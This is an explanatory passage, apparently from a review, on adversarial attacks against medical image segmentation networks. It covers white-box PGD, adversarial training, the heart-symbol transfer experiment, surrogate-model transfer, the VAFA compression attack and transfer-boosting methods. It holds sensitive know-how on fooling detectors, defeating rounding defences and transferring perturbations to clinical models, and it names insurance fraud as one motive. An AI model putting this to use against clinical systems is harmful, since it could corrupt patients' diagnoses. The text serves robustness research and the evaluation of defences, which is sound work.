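A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the noise level. If PGD lowers a model's Dice score to 0.47, the worst possible score at that noise level is 0.47 or lower. A better attack might lower the score further, as AutoPGD did on the CT and MRI volumes. Developers can use the worst case to compare models and look for weaknesses before release.

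Wang and Xu had the model's weights and fed the altered images straight into the model. They infer from their results that professional settings urgently need serious security measures. That conclusion also depends on whether outsiders can obtain a clinical model's weights and alter the scans it receives, and the experiment tested neither.

### Adversarial training

The most studied defence, adversarial training, uses attacks to teach the network. Dong and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

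min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with no pixel change above ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) notes that solving the inner problem exactly is intractable, so developers approximate the solution with an attack such as PGD. Gu and colleagues split each batch of training images in half, attack one half using the network's current weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on both halves. They repeat this with the next batch, computing new perturbations because the old ones may not work on the updated weights.

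Their results for PSPNet on everyday photographs, at a noise level of 8/255, show how much this helps. The scores are mean IoU, and DDCAT is an earlier adversarial training method for segmentation.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DDCAT | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| With 3-step PGD | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| With 3-step SegPGD | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
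| With 7-step PGD | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| With 7-step SegPGD | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The best network kept about a quarter of its clean score under the longer attack, while the ordinary network kept almost none. This improvement came with little loss of clean accuracy, but a mask with an IoU of 0.19 would still be useless in a clinic. On street scenes, the best score under the same attack was 0.23, compared with a clean score of 0.70.

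Daza and colleagues also made a medical segmentation network generally more robust, usually without much loss on clean scans. They used "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation because it reuses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. The gain was greater for large or sharply defined structures, such as the liver and the left atrium of the heart. This is a drawback in cancer imaging, where the structure of interest may be a small tumour with a blurred edge.

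Training time is another obstacle, since adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to Gu and colleagues. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, add that it often lowers accuracy on clean images. They attribute this to the patterns the network learns to rely on. Attacks that corrupt fine detail during training lead it to depend on coarse structure and neglect edges, while attacks that corrupt coarse structure lead it to depend too much on detail. Their alternative adds noise inside the network during training and filters out the diagonal fine detail that noise affects most. They report smaller drops in accuracy under PGD on CT and ultrasound images, and further gains when they combined the method with adversarial training. Other groups have tried to improve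 the training attacks. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, report greater robustness from attacks that exploit the relationships between neighbouring parts of an image.

### Testing a defence against an informed attacker

The same DDCAT network looks like the best defence in the table after 10 steps of PGD and the worst after 100. An attacker who holds the weights can run all 100 steps on their own computer, so the score after 100 steps is the relevant one. Gu and colleagues also point out that networks trained against standard one-step attacks tend to resist only one-step attacks.

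Other defences fail because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose that a hospital rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before segmentation. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the system appears robust. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent, and then look for pixels close to a rounding boundary. Rounding turns a change of 0.002 in such a pixel, from 0.549 to 0.551, into a change of 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

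Detectors have a similar weakness. Dong and colleagues describe a detector as a second network that learns to separate altered scans from genuine ones. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can add its loss to the attack's own loss and search for a perturbation that spoils the mask while the detector still labels the scan genuine. A test in which the attacker ignores the detector measures only how well it catches attackers who do not know about it. In 2019, Ozbulak and colleagues wrote that numerous proposed defences had proved ineffective in later studies.

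A white-box test should give the attacker the whole system, including any filter or detector, and let them adapt the attack to it. It should also include several kinds of attack. The defences that Dietrich and McShannon tried on thyroid ultrasound partly countered the speckle attack but did nothing against the frequency attack, so a test with speckle alone would have overstated their protection. An attack that uses no gradient, such as the query-based Square attack in AutoAttack, can expose a defence that only hides the gradient.

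The fairest score uses the worst result for each image across all the attacks. If one attack ruins half the masks and another ruins the other half, the model looks half safe against each, although an attacker with both could ruin every mask. Daza and colleagues scored their models this way, but they ran AutoPGD for only five steps in their main tests and at most 20 in supplementary ones, so their defended network may be less robust than its scores suggest.

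## The heart-symbol experiment and the argument for limited risk

White-box results don't show how much of the damage depends on having the exact weights. Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Heart Attack*, a preprint also titled *State-of-the-art segmentation network fooled to segment a heart symbol* (2021). They attacked the same chest X-rays using the target network's weights and then those of a nearly identical network. They could force the target to produce an outline of their choice only when they used its own weights. They concluded that the risk from such attacks is limited.

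### Two networks and one attack

The X-rays came from the JSRT database, a public collection of 247 chest images from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology. Bortsova and colleagues used one network as the target and another as the surrogate. The two networks had the same architecture and shared 77 of their 100 training images. They tested the attacks on 20 images.

Every attack used PGD with 100 steps. The five noise levels were 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 1 to 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the targeted attack, the target mask replaced the anatomical heart with a heart symbol, as on a playing card, and kept the usual outlines of the lungs and clavicles.

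The two versions of each attack used the same images, steps and noise levels, and differed only in which network supplied the gradient. The attacker with the surrogate knew the target's architecture, its training procedure and about three quarters of its training images, so a wrong guess about the target's design could not explain why an attack failed on it.

### Drawing the symbol with the weights

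At a noise level of 0.04, the white-box attack made the network draw a small heart symbol with an IoU of 0.978. This is more accurate than the network's normal segmentation of the heart, which matches the experts' outlines with an IoU of 0.87 on clean images.

No patient's heart is shaped like the symbol, and neither network had seen that shape in training, so it is a harder test than the plausible masks of Ozbulak and colleagues, whose attack also had no fixed noise level. The networks label each pixel, and no later step checks whether the resulting outline could belong to a heart.

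Bortsova and colleagues found that producing the heart symbol did not appear to need more noise than an untargeted attack by the same method, which had already brought the IoU almost to zero at a noise level of 0.02. An attacker with the weights therefore has little reason to settle for an arbitrary error instead of choosing the mask in advance.

### Where the white-box attack struggled

A playing-card heart is not a very useful target, because any doctor who looked at the mask would see that something was wrong. An attacker would more likely want an organ to appear slightly too large or too small. Bortsova and colleagues therefore also tried to shrink and enlarge the outlines of the heart, lungs and clavicles, again using the model's weights.

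These attacks had two limits. One was that they had difficulty extending a structure into regions whose brightness and texture differed from its own. To widen a heart mask, for example, an attacker has to make the network label lung as heart, although lung is much darker on an X-ray. A perturbation of a few brightness steps barely changes that contrast, so it has to overcome strong evidence for the correct label at every pixel whose label it changes.

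The other limit was that the network had learned which structures tend to lie next to each other, so the attacks sometimes had difficulty producing a mask that broke those patterns. For instance, removing a strip from the edge of an organ means giving the strip another label, and that label may rarely appear beside the organ in the training masks.

Both limits cast some doubt on the idea that a white-box attacker can draw anything. The attack can still be harmful, because a small change can move a measurement across a threshold. In the earlier cardiothoracic example, ten extra pixels of heart width were enough. If every row of that mask widened in proportion, the new mask would still have an IoU of 130/140, or 0.93, with the old one.

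### The symbol without the weights

When Bortsova and colleagues computed the perturbation on the surrogate, the target's heart masks reached an IoU of only 0.368 with the small symbol, again at 0.04. An unaltered heart outline already scores about 0.35 because the symbol sits roughly where the heart is, so the attack barely increased the overlap.

The white-box results are enough to show this. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the distance between any two masks is at most the sum of their distances to a third. The masks from the white-box attack were 0.022 from the symbol and 0.66 from the correct heart outline. The symbol and the correct outline must therefore be between 0.66 − 0.022 and 0.66 + 0.022 apart, which puts their IoU between about 0.32 and 0.36. The same reasoning holds for averages over the test images.

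A small change to the mask can produce an IoU of 0.368 with the symbol. Suppose, as an invented example, that the heart covers 1,000 pixels and that the symbol covers 350 of them and none outside. The untouched heart outline already has an IoU of 350/1,000, or 0.35, with the symbol. Removing only 49 of the 650 heart pixels outside the symbol raises the IoU to 350/951, or 0.368. The transferred masks also kept an IoU of 0.84 with the correct outline, so the target model was still producing a fairly normal heart outline.

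Most likely no image showed the symbol, although the average could hide a success on one patient. If the attack had fully reshaped one heart out of 20 and left the rest at 0.35, the mean would have been about 0.38, and the actual mean is lower.

At the same noise level, the transferred attack raised the average IoU of the other organs, the lungs and clavicles, from 0.910 to 0.945. The attacker's mask kept these organs in their correct places, so pushing the target model's output towards that mask made their outlines more accurate. The surrogate's gradient evidently transferred some information about which label the attacker wanted at each pixel.

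The likely reason is that those corrections were small. Networks are least certain near the edge of an organ, where a weak perturbation can change a label, whereas the symbol required changes deep inside the heart, where the network is confident. On a disc 130 pixels across, moving the whole outline by one pixel changes the IoU by about 0.03, which is close to the improvement in the other organs. A transferred perturbation may therefore be able to shift an outline by about a pixel in a chosen direction. Widening a heart by ten pixels requires a shift of about five pixels on each side, and these results don't establish that a transferred perturbation could achieve that.

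### Untargeted damage from the same surrogate

The surrogate was much more useful to an attacker who did not care what the wrong mask looked like. The table gives the target model's mean IoU with the experts' outlines across the organs when the untargeted perturbation was generated on the surrogate.

| Noise level (scale −1 to 1) | Share of intensity range | Mean IoU | Loss compared with clean images |
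|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.903 | – |
| 0.04 | 2% | 0.747 | 0.156 |
| 0.08 | 4% | 0.455 | 0.448 |
| 0.16 | 8% | 0.127 | 0.776 |

Transferred untargeted attacks reduce accuracy by more than Bortsova and colleagues suggest when they call the loss small. A network whose average IoU has dropped from 0.90 to 0.75 is a good deal worse at its job. At 0.08 it loses half of its score, and neither that result nor the one at 0.16 can reasonably be called small. Their description is understandable in comparison with the white-box attack, which left almost nothing of the score at 0.02.

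Noise of 20 steps out of 255 may well be visible in smooth parts of an X-ray, so the last row of the table probably overstates what an attacker could do unnoticed. The middle rows are harder to dismiss because researchers who test models on everyday photographs commonly use 8/255, which is 3.1% of the range and falls between 0.04 and 0.08. At that level, the transferred attack would leave a mean IoU somewhere between 0.75 and 0.46.

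The same numbers give a rough idea of how good a substitute the surrogate was. With the target model's weights, a perturbation of 0.02 brought the score almost to zero. The transferred attack still left a score of 0.127 at 0.16, so the attacker without the weights needed a perturbation at least eight times as large. Suppose, as in the earlier simplification, that the target's score is a weighted sum of pixels, with pixel weights of equal size. A perturbation with one eighth of the full effect would then move about 56% of the pixels in the harmful direction and 44% in the other. Random noise has about 1/184 of the full effect, so by this crude measure the surrogate's perturbation was still more than 20 times as effective as random noise.

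The surrogate did real damage in the untargeted attack because any pixel that changes to any wrong label helps that attack. A gradient that is right only slightly more often than wrong can therefore still ruin a mask if the noise is strong enough. The surrogate failed to draw the symbol because that requires thousands of pixels to change to particular labels while their neighbours stay as they are, and changing scattered pixels correctly does not produce a shape.

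### The argument in five premises

The step from these results to a claim about risk takes more than the experiment. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A useful manipulation requires a mask that the attacker has chosen in advance.
2. In this experiment, an attacker without the target's weights could not force a chosen mask.
3. The same is true for other data, other models and other methods of attack.
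4. Attackers cannot get the exact weights of the models they want to attack.
5. The untargeted damage that an attacker can do without the weights is a minor risk.

Therefore, the risk from adversarial attacks on medical segmentation is limited.

Bortsova and colleagues claim in their discussion that the risk is limited where an attacker cannot know the target's weights, but they leave out that condition in their conclusion. The conditional claim needs premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the broader one also needs premise 4.

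The difference matters when a model's weights leak or its developer publishes them. The conditional claim could still be true but would not apply to that model, while the broader claim would be wrong about it. The white-box results in the same preprint would then be the relevant measure of the danger. The experiment provides no evidence about premise 4, because the researchers trained both networks themselves and gave the attacker the weights or withheld them as the test required. Finding out whether real attackers can get the weights would take evidence about companies, hospitals and published models.

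Premise 4 also leaves a gap even if it is true. An attacker without the exact weights may still have an older version of the model, or the public model from which a company made it. Either may be much closer to the target than an independently trained network. The surrogate in the experiment was trained on much the same images as the target, but it was not an earlier version of it. Premise 3 must also hold for these related models, and the heart-symbol result provides little evidence about them.

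### How much the experiment supports

Premise 2 is well supported as a claim about one experiment. The attacker's surrogate was about as good as anyone could hope to train without the weights, yet the attack hardly moved the heart outline. Most outsiders would know less about the training data, which would normally make the same attack weaker. The attacker had an advantage in this respect, so the failure is more informative than it would have been with a poor surrogate.

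The experiment tested only one surrogate against one target. Another two training runs might have produced networks with more similar gradients, or less similar ones. An attacker could also train several surrogates and look for a perturbation that works on all of them, which might depend less on the peculiarities of any one. Even if the attack failed on all 20 test images, its true success rate could be as high as about 14% per image, at 95% confidence. That rate would be of little use to an attacker targeting one particular patient's scan, but it might be enough for one who can alter hundreds of scans.

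The experiment also used the simplest transfer method available, which is to run PGD on the surrogate and apply the result to the target. Bortsova and colleagues acknowledge that stronger transfer methods might succeed where theirs failed. This caveat is serious because premise 3 is that they would fail. Even running the same attack for longer might help, as it did in one of Suya and colleagues' tests on classifiers.

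The attacker also made no queries to the target model. An attacker who can query it could start from a transferred perturbation, inspect the returned mask and correct the perturbation where the outline is wrong. Even a weak surrogate may therefore provide a useful starting point. The experiment doesn't show whether these corrections would succeed or how many queries they would take.

All the images came from one small public dataset of chest X-rays, which are two-dimensional, fairly standardised images of large structures. A network that segments tumours in CT volumes has to find small objects with blurred edges, and the experiment doesn't show whether its errors would be easier or harder for an attacker to control.

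Any defence of premise 3 must also account for the classifier experiments of Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, in which transfer depended heavily on pre-training and training data. They recommend simulating various attack scenarios and differences between target and surrogate before estimating a system's robustness. The heart-symbol study tested only one such difference, a partial change of training images.

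The two studies, which share a lead author, also give rather different impressions of the danger. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues regard attacks without full access to the target as the most realistic scenario for medical systems. They consider these attacks serious enough to advise developers not to rely only on standard architectures and public datasets, and not to disclose design specifications. The difference may come partly from the tasks. One of their classifiers decides whether a slide of lymph node tissue contains metastatic cancer. Because it has only two possible answers, any wrong answer is the one an attacker would have chosen, and targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. A segmentation mask can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, so the two kinds of attack differ widely, and the argument for limited risk depends on that difference.

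### How exact a mask does an attacker need?

Premise 1 is ambiguous because "a chosen mask" can mean either one exact outline or any outline with a certain property. The heart-symbol attack aimed for one exact outline, and the IoU of 0.978 measures how closely the result matched it. An example of the second meaning is any heart outline wide enough to push the cardiothoracic ratio above 0.50. Very many masks have that property, and any plausible-looking one would suffice for an attacker who wants a false diagnosis of an enlarged heart.

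The premise is doubtful if read strictly, because an insurance fraudster doesn't need an outline that is exact to the pixel. A looser reading is more believable, but premise 2 no longer matches it, because the experiment tested only whether an attacker without the weights could force one exact and very unusual shape. Bortsova and colleagues tried transferring the heart-symbol and untargeted attacks, but not the attacks that shrank or enlarged organs. They therefore tested the manipulation most likely to interest a fraudster only for an attacker who had the weights.

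Resizing attacks might or might not work when transferred from a surrogate model. The small improvement in the lungs and clavicles suggests that transferred perturbations can move an edge in a chosen direction. But enlarging an organ into tissue of a different brightness was difficult even with the exact gradient, and would be harder with a surrogate's. To test this directly, researchers could transfer the resizing attacks and report the change in each organ's width or area as well as the IoU. The IoU alone could miss a successful attack, because a widened heart mask can cross the diagnostic threshold and still have an IoU of 0.93 with the original.

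Premise 5 has the least support from the study's numbers. An attacker who wants to discredit a hospital's software, or to make its staff redraw every outline by hand, does not need to produce a chosen mask, and at 0.08 the surrogate was enough to halve the average score. The resulting masks may be so obviously wrong that a clinician discards them, in which case the harm is mostly lost time. The IoU scores do not show whether this would happen, because they do not measure how the masks look to the people who would have to use them.

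## Attacks computed on a surrogate model

In the heart-symbol experiment, attacks computed on a surrogate model could not make the target model produce a chosen mask, but they did considerable untargeted damage to its segmentations. Whether the same holds for other networks, other scans and better methods depends largely on what the surrogate and the target have in common.

### Why perturbations transfer

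Networks trained for the same task learn from similar images with the same correct answers, so they rely on many of the same patterns. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues explain transfer through decision boundaries, the borders at which a network switches from one answer to another. They cite Tramèr and co-workers, who found that the boundaries of different networks are on average closer to each other than to the images. A perturbation that moves an image across one network's boundary will therefore often move it across another's.

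A weighted-sum model shows how much of the effect is left. Suppose that the surrogate and the target both compute the score for "heart" as a weighted sum of the same pixels, that all the weights have the same size, and that the two models agree on the sign of 55% of them. The attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. In the target, 55% of these changes lower the score and 45% raise it, so the share of the white-box shift that survives is

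55% − 45% = 10%

More generally, if the surrogate and the target agree on a share p of the signs, the attack keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of the shift. It keeps half when p is 75% and none when p is 50%, because the surrogate's signs are then no better than random guesses.

In the earlier example with 40,000 inputs, the white-box attack lowered the score by 1.6, from 0.8 to −0.8, and changed the label. With this surrogate, the score would fall by only 0.16, to 0.64. The probability of heart would drop from 0.69 to 0.65, and the label would stay the same. At this strength, the attack can change a heart label only where the probability of heart was below 0.54. To lower the score by 1.6 with this surrogate, the attacker would have to raise the noise level tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.4.

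Real weights differ in size, and this can help the attacker. Suppose a tenth of the pixels carry half of the total weight, and the surrogate has the right sign for 75% of those pixels but only 50% of the others. The surrogate then has the right sign for only 52.5% of all pixels, but the attack still achieves a quarter of the shift it would achieve with every sign right. Something like this is plausible, because two networks are most likely to share the patterns that matter most for the task.

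### Why a chosen mask loses more

An untargeted attack still does harm when it only partly succeeds, but a targeted attack may then achieve nothing. In the earlier invented example, the heart has 1,000 pixels and the symbol covers 350 of them. If a transferred perturbation changes 30% of the labels the attacker wants to change, the untargeted attack removes 300 pixels from the heart, and the IoU with the correct outline falls from 1 to 0.70. The targeted attack has to remove the 650 heart pixels outside the symbol but removes only 195. The IoU with the symbol rises from 0.35 to 0.43 (350/805), and the mask looks like a damaged heart. To reach an IoU of 0.90, the attack would have to remove 94% of those 650 pixels.

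The targeted attack also has to push neighbouring parts of the mask in opposite directions. Just outside the edge of the symbol, the score for heart must fall, and just inside it must stay high, although both scores depend on nearly the same pixels. Suppose two such points share all 40,000 inputs, and their weights have the same sign for 90% of them. Changing any pixel in that 90% moves both scores the same way, so only the other 10% can separate them. An attacker who knew the target's weights could lower both scores by 1.44 but could move them in opposite directions by only 0.16 each.

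With a surrogate that agrees on 55% of the signs, these shifts shrink to 0.144 and 0.016. Both attacks lose nine tenths of their effect, but the targeted attack's shift was much smaller to begin with. An attacker with the exact weights can make up for a small separation by running many steps and correcting the outline after each one. With a surrogate, those corrections improve the outline on the surrogate rather than on the network under attack.

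### Shared pre-training, data and architecture

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues measured how much each kind of similarity between surrogate and target matters. They tested classifiers, not segmentation models, on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and detecting metastatic cancer in tissue slides. All attacks were untargeted and used no queries. The noise level in the main experiments was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the intensity range.

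They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the classifier ranks the healthy image higher in most pairs.

One of their tests supports the idea that transfer depends on how the changes are arranged. Transferred PGD perturbations lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.56 on eye photographs, from 0.75 to 0.57 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.56 on tissue slides. When the researchers shuffled each perturbation, so that the same changes landed on random pixels, the AUC fell by no more than 0.01 on any task.

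The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over the Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 architectures. "Other data" means an equally large set of images from different patients in the same collection.

| Surrogate compared with target | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both trained from random weights** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
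| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| **Both pre-trained on ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Other architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

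Pre-training both the surrogate and the target on everyday photographs had the largest effect, at least on the eye photographs. There, transferred perturbations reversed almost the whole ranking, and even a surrogate with a different architecture lowered the AUC to 0.24. When only the target was pre-trained, the AUC stayed at 0.80, so the attacker needs to match the target's pre-training to benefit.

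The effect was smaller on X-rays and reversed on tissue slides. This matches how much pre-training improved performance on clean images, where it raised the AUC by 0.08 for eye photographs, by 0.03 for X-rays and not at all for slides. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when it is useful, which makes two such networks more alike. Identical starting weights cannot fully explain the effect, because pre-training also helped attacks between different architectures, which start from different weights.

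When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, training the surrogate on different patients' images weakened the attack on all three tasks. The target's AUC under attack rose by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.26. Both sets of images came from the same collection, and an outsider would face a larger mismatch. When the surrogate's training data was also halved, the eye classifier's AUC under attack was 0.75. When the architectures differed, using different patients' images had much less effect, except on eye photographs.

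A small private dataset does not necessarily protect a model. The researchers trained some targets on a tenth of the images and attacked them with surrogates trained on other patients' images. The accuracy of a pre-trained eye classifier fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The accuracy of its counterpart trained from random weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that classifier was not much better than guessing before the attack, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

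These numbers don't convert into Dice scores, but they show that attackers "without the weights" can have very different chances of success. Large noise levels also call for caution. When the lead researchers compared altered and original X-rays side by side, they could see subtle changes at 0.02. In the heart-symbol study, the surrogate attack needed noise of 0.08, on the same scale, to halve the target's score. A clinician would not normally have the original for comparison, but noise four times as large might be hard to miss.

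### Six networks and four sets of scans

Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test of these attacks on segmentation in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six networks from random weights: two convolutional networks (U-Net and SegResNet), two that use Transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR) and two that combine convolutions with Mamba, a newer way of relating distant parts of a scan. They used each network in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other five.

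They repeated this on four datasets. BTCV contains 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs, AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 abdominal CT scans, ACDC has 150 heart MRI scans, and Hecktor has 524 CT and PET scans of patients with head and neck cancer. The pixel-based attacks had a noise level of 8/255, and all the attacks were untargeted. The table shows how many points each attack lowered the Dice score when the U-Net was the surrogate, where a point is 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. The first figure is the drop for the U-Net itself, and the second is the average drop for the other five networks.

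| Dataset | PGD | FGSM | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV, abdominal organs | 43.7 / 1.3 | 26.2 / 3.4 | 56.2 / 43.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k, abdominal organs | 47.7 / 2.9 | 29.9 / 6.4 | 55.9 / 49.1 |
| ACDC, heart | 64.1 / 2.0 | 30.0 / 3.7 | 35.7 / 23.3 |
| Hecktor, head and neck tumours | 39.8 / 5.7 | 30.1 / 12.7 | 29.6 / 8.4 |

On BTCV, PGD ruined the U-Net's masks but barely changed those of the other five networks. Those five lost 1.3 points, not much more than the 0.7 they lost to random noise. If PGD were the only method available, these results would support the case for limited risk better than the heart-symbol study does.

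FGSM did less damage than PGD to the surrogate but more to the other networks. Malik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that PGD, which takes many steps, exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks lack. FGSM takes only one step, so it is less likely to overfit.

PGD transferred much better in the heart-symbol study, where it halved the target's score at a noise level only somewhat above 8/255. The surrogate and target in that study had the same architecture, unlike any pair in the benchmark. Within the benchmark, attacks also tended to transfer better between closely related networks. PGD perturbations computed on one Mamba network lowered the other Mamba network's score on BTCV by 9.3 points, while no other network lost more than 4.7. The two studies differ in other ways, such as the number of attack steps and whether they used 2D images or volumes, so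 architecture may not explain all of the difference in transfer.

### An attack that compresses the scan

VAFA, the attack that transferred well between the abdominal networks, changes the scan's frequencies instead of adding noise to its voxels. Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*. It works much like JPEG compression, except that the attacker chooses the settings to degrade the segmentation as much as possible.

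The attack divides the scan into cubes. It then uses the discrete cosine transform to express each cube as a sum of wave patterns that range from broad to fine. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. The attack divides each coefficient by an entry in a table, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies it by the same entry. If the entry is 20, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40, because 47/20 rounds to 2. A coefficient of 7 becomes 0, and that pattern disappears from the cube.

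All the table entries start at 1. At each step, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to raise or lower every entry so that the segmentation loss increases, while a second term in the calculation keeps the altered scan structurally similar to the original. A cap on the entries, instead of a noise level, limits the damage to the image. Malik and colleagues used cubes 32 voxels wide and a cap of 30. Each cube has 32,768 table entries, one per voxel, which gives the attacker plenty of control over what to remove.

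Malik and colleagues added only the low, middle or high frequencies of each VAFA perturbation to the scan and found that the low frequencies, which make up its broad patterns, caused most of the damage. They suggest that changes to broad patterns affect features that many networks share. This would fit the weighted-sum model, in which a perturbation transfers well if it acts mainly on pixels or patterns whose weights are similar in the two networks.

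The benchmark does not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that compression removes information from the scan and any network may do worse as a result. If so, the surrogate would contribute little, and an attacker could do much the same damage by setting every table entry to a high value. Malik and colleagues compared VAFA only with random Gaussian noise, which leaves the broad patterns largely intact. A fairer control would shuffle the table entries within each cube, much as the classifier study shuffled its perturbations.

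The size of the effect on BTCV also depends heavily on the cap. When Malik and colleagues lowered it from 30 to 20, the average loss for the other five networks fell from 43.4 points to 11.0 with the U-Net as surrogate. With the other surrogates, the averages at the lower cap ranged from 2.5 to 20.8 points. On AbdomenCT-1k, the same reduction barely changed the average loss, which went from 49.1 points to 49.4. This difference is odd because both datasets consist of abdominal CT scans, so the figure of 43.4 is best read as the result of one setting.

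### Is the compression visible?

VAFA does not limit the change to each voxel, so its strength cannot be compared with PGD's by noise level. Hanif and colleagues instead used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares how a neural network represents two images. In their version, higher scores mean the images look more alike. They attacked UNETR and a successor, UNETR++, on abdominal CT scans, with access to both models' weights.

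| Attack | UNETR: similarity | UNETR: Dice | UNETR++: similarity | UNETR++: Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.3 | – | 84.7 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 95.7 | 77.5 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 95.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 67.1 |
| VAFA, cap 20 | 97.5 | 32.2 | 94.2 | 45.3 |
| VAFA, cap 30 | 96.9 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 39.3 |

By this measure, VAFA at either cap changed the scans less than PGD at 8/255 but did much more damage to the masks. Malik and colleagues found the same tendency except on the heart MRI scans, where PGD's images stayed closer to the originals. VAFA's greater damage therefore does not seem to come from a more visible change.

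However, a similarity score can't show whether a radiologist would notice the changes. Heavy compression may blur fine detail or leave faint edges between cubes, while PGD does not. A radiologist who saw these signs might still blame ordinary compression or a poor scan rather than an attack.

### Tumours and a larger model

VAFA transferred poorly on the head and neck scans. With the U-Net as surrogate, it lowered the other networks' scores by 8.4 points, compared with 12.7 for single-step FGSM. It was also weaker on these scans than on BTCV when the attacker had the weights, lowering the six networks' scores by an average of 26.7 points, compared with 56.2 on BTCV. A method that works well on large abdominal organs may therefore be a poor choice for tumours.

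The pixel-based attacks transferred better on this dataset than on the other three, so Malik and colleagues' description of a general lack of transfer here is accurate mainly for VAFA. PGD perturbations from SwinUNETR lowered the other networks' scores by 15.9 points, compared with 3.5 on BTCV, and one pairing lost 25. The researchers had trained these networks for 500 passes through the data instead of 5,000, and to segment tumours instead of organs. Either difference might have affected transfer, and the benchmark does not separate their effects.

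They also tested the altered scans on SAM-Med3D, a general-purpose medical model trained on a much larger collection. Its Dice score on BTCV was 72 to 73 under PGD and 65 to 67 under VAFA. PGD hardly transfers on these scans, so its scores can serve as a rough baseline, and VAFA lowered the score by about 7 points from there. The gap was closer to 15 points on the heart scans, and there was no consistent gap on the tumour scans.

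Malik and colleagues attribute SAM-Med3D's resistance to its large-scale training, but it was also the target that differed most from the surrogates. Each of the six smaller networks was trained on the same dataset as the surrogate used to attack it, an advantage that few outside attackers would have. In the classifier study, training the surrogate on different data weakened the attack even when nothing else changed. An attack computed on a model more like SAM-Med3D would help show whether SAM-Med3D is intrinsically robust or just unlike these surrogates.

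### Methods that improve transfer

If overfitting to the surrogate is the problem, an attacker can try to compute a less specialised perturbation. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. The attacker can also estimate which internal features matter most to the surrogate's answer and disrupt those instead of simply raising the loss at the output. In 2023, Jia and co-workers developed TranSegPGD, a version of PGD designed for transfer between segmentation models.

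Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several such methods in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*. They used everyday photographs, not medical images, but they trained the surrogate and the targets on separate halves of the training set, which avoids one weakness of the volumetric benchmark. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, and the noise level was 8/255. The table shows the mean IoU of three targets under attacks computed on a PSPNet. The last row shows an attack that uses no segmentation model.

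| Attack | DeepLabV3+ with ResNet101 | DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet | FCN with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.258 |
| PGD | 0.615 | 0.464 | 0.194 |
| Input diversity | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.215 |
| Feature-level attack (NAA) | 0.367 | 0.248 | 0.145 |
| Data-distribution attack | 0.572 | 0.456 | 0.185 |

The feature-level attack roughly halved the score of the first target, although the attacker knew neither its architecture nor its training images. Input diversity was less reliable, beating PGD on only one of these three targets and on none when Li, Zhang and colleagues used a different surrogate. An attack that transfers better between classifiers may not transfer better between segmentation models.

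In the same comparison, a shared architecture again helped the attack considerably. When the surrogate and target were both PSPNets, PGD lowered the target's mean IoU from 0.716 to 0.159. Shared pre-training probably contributed, as it did with the eye classifiers.

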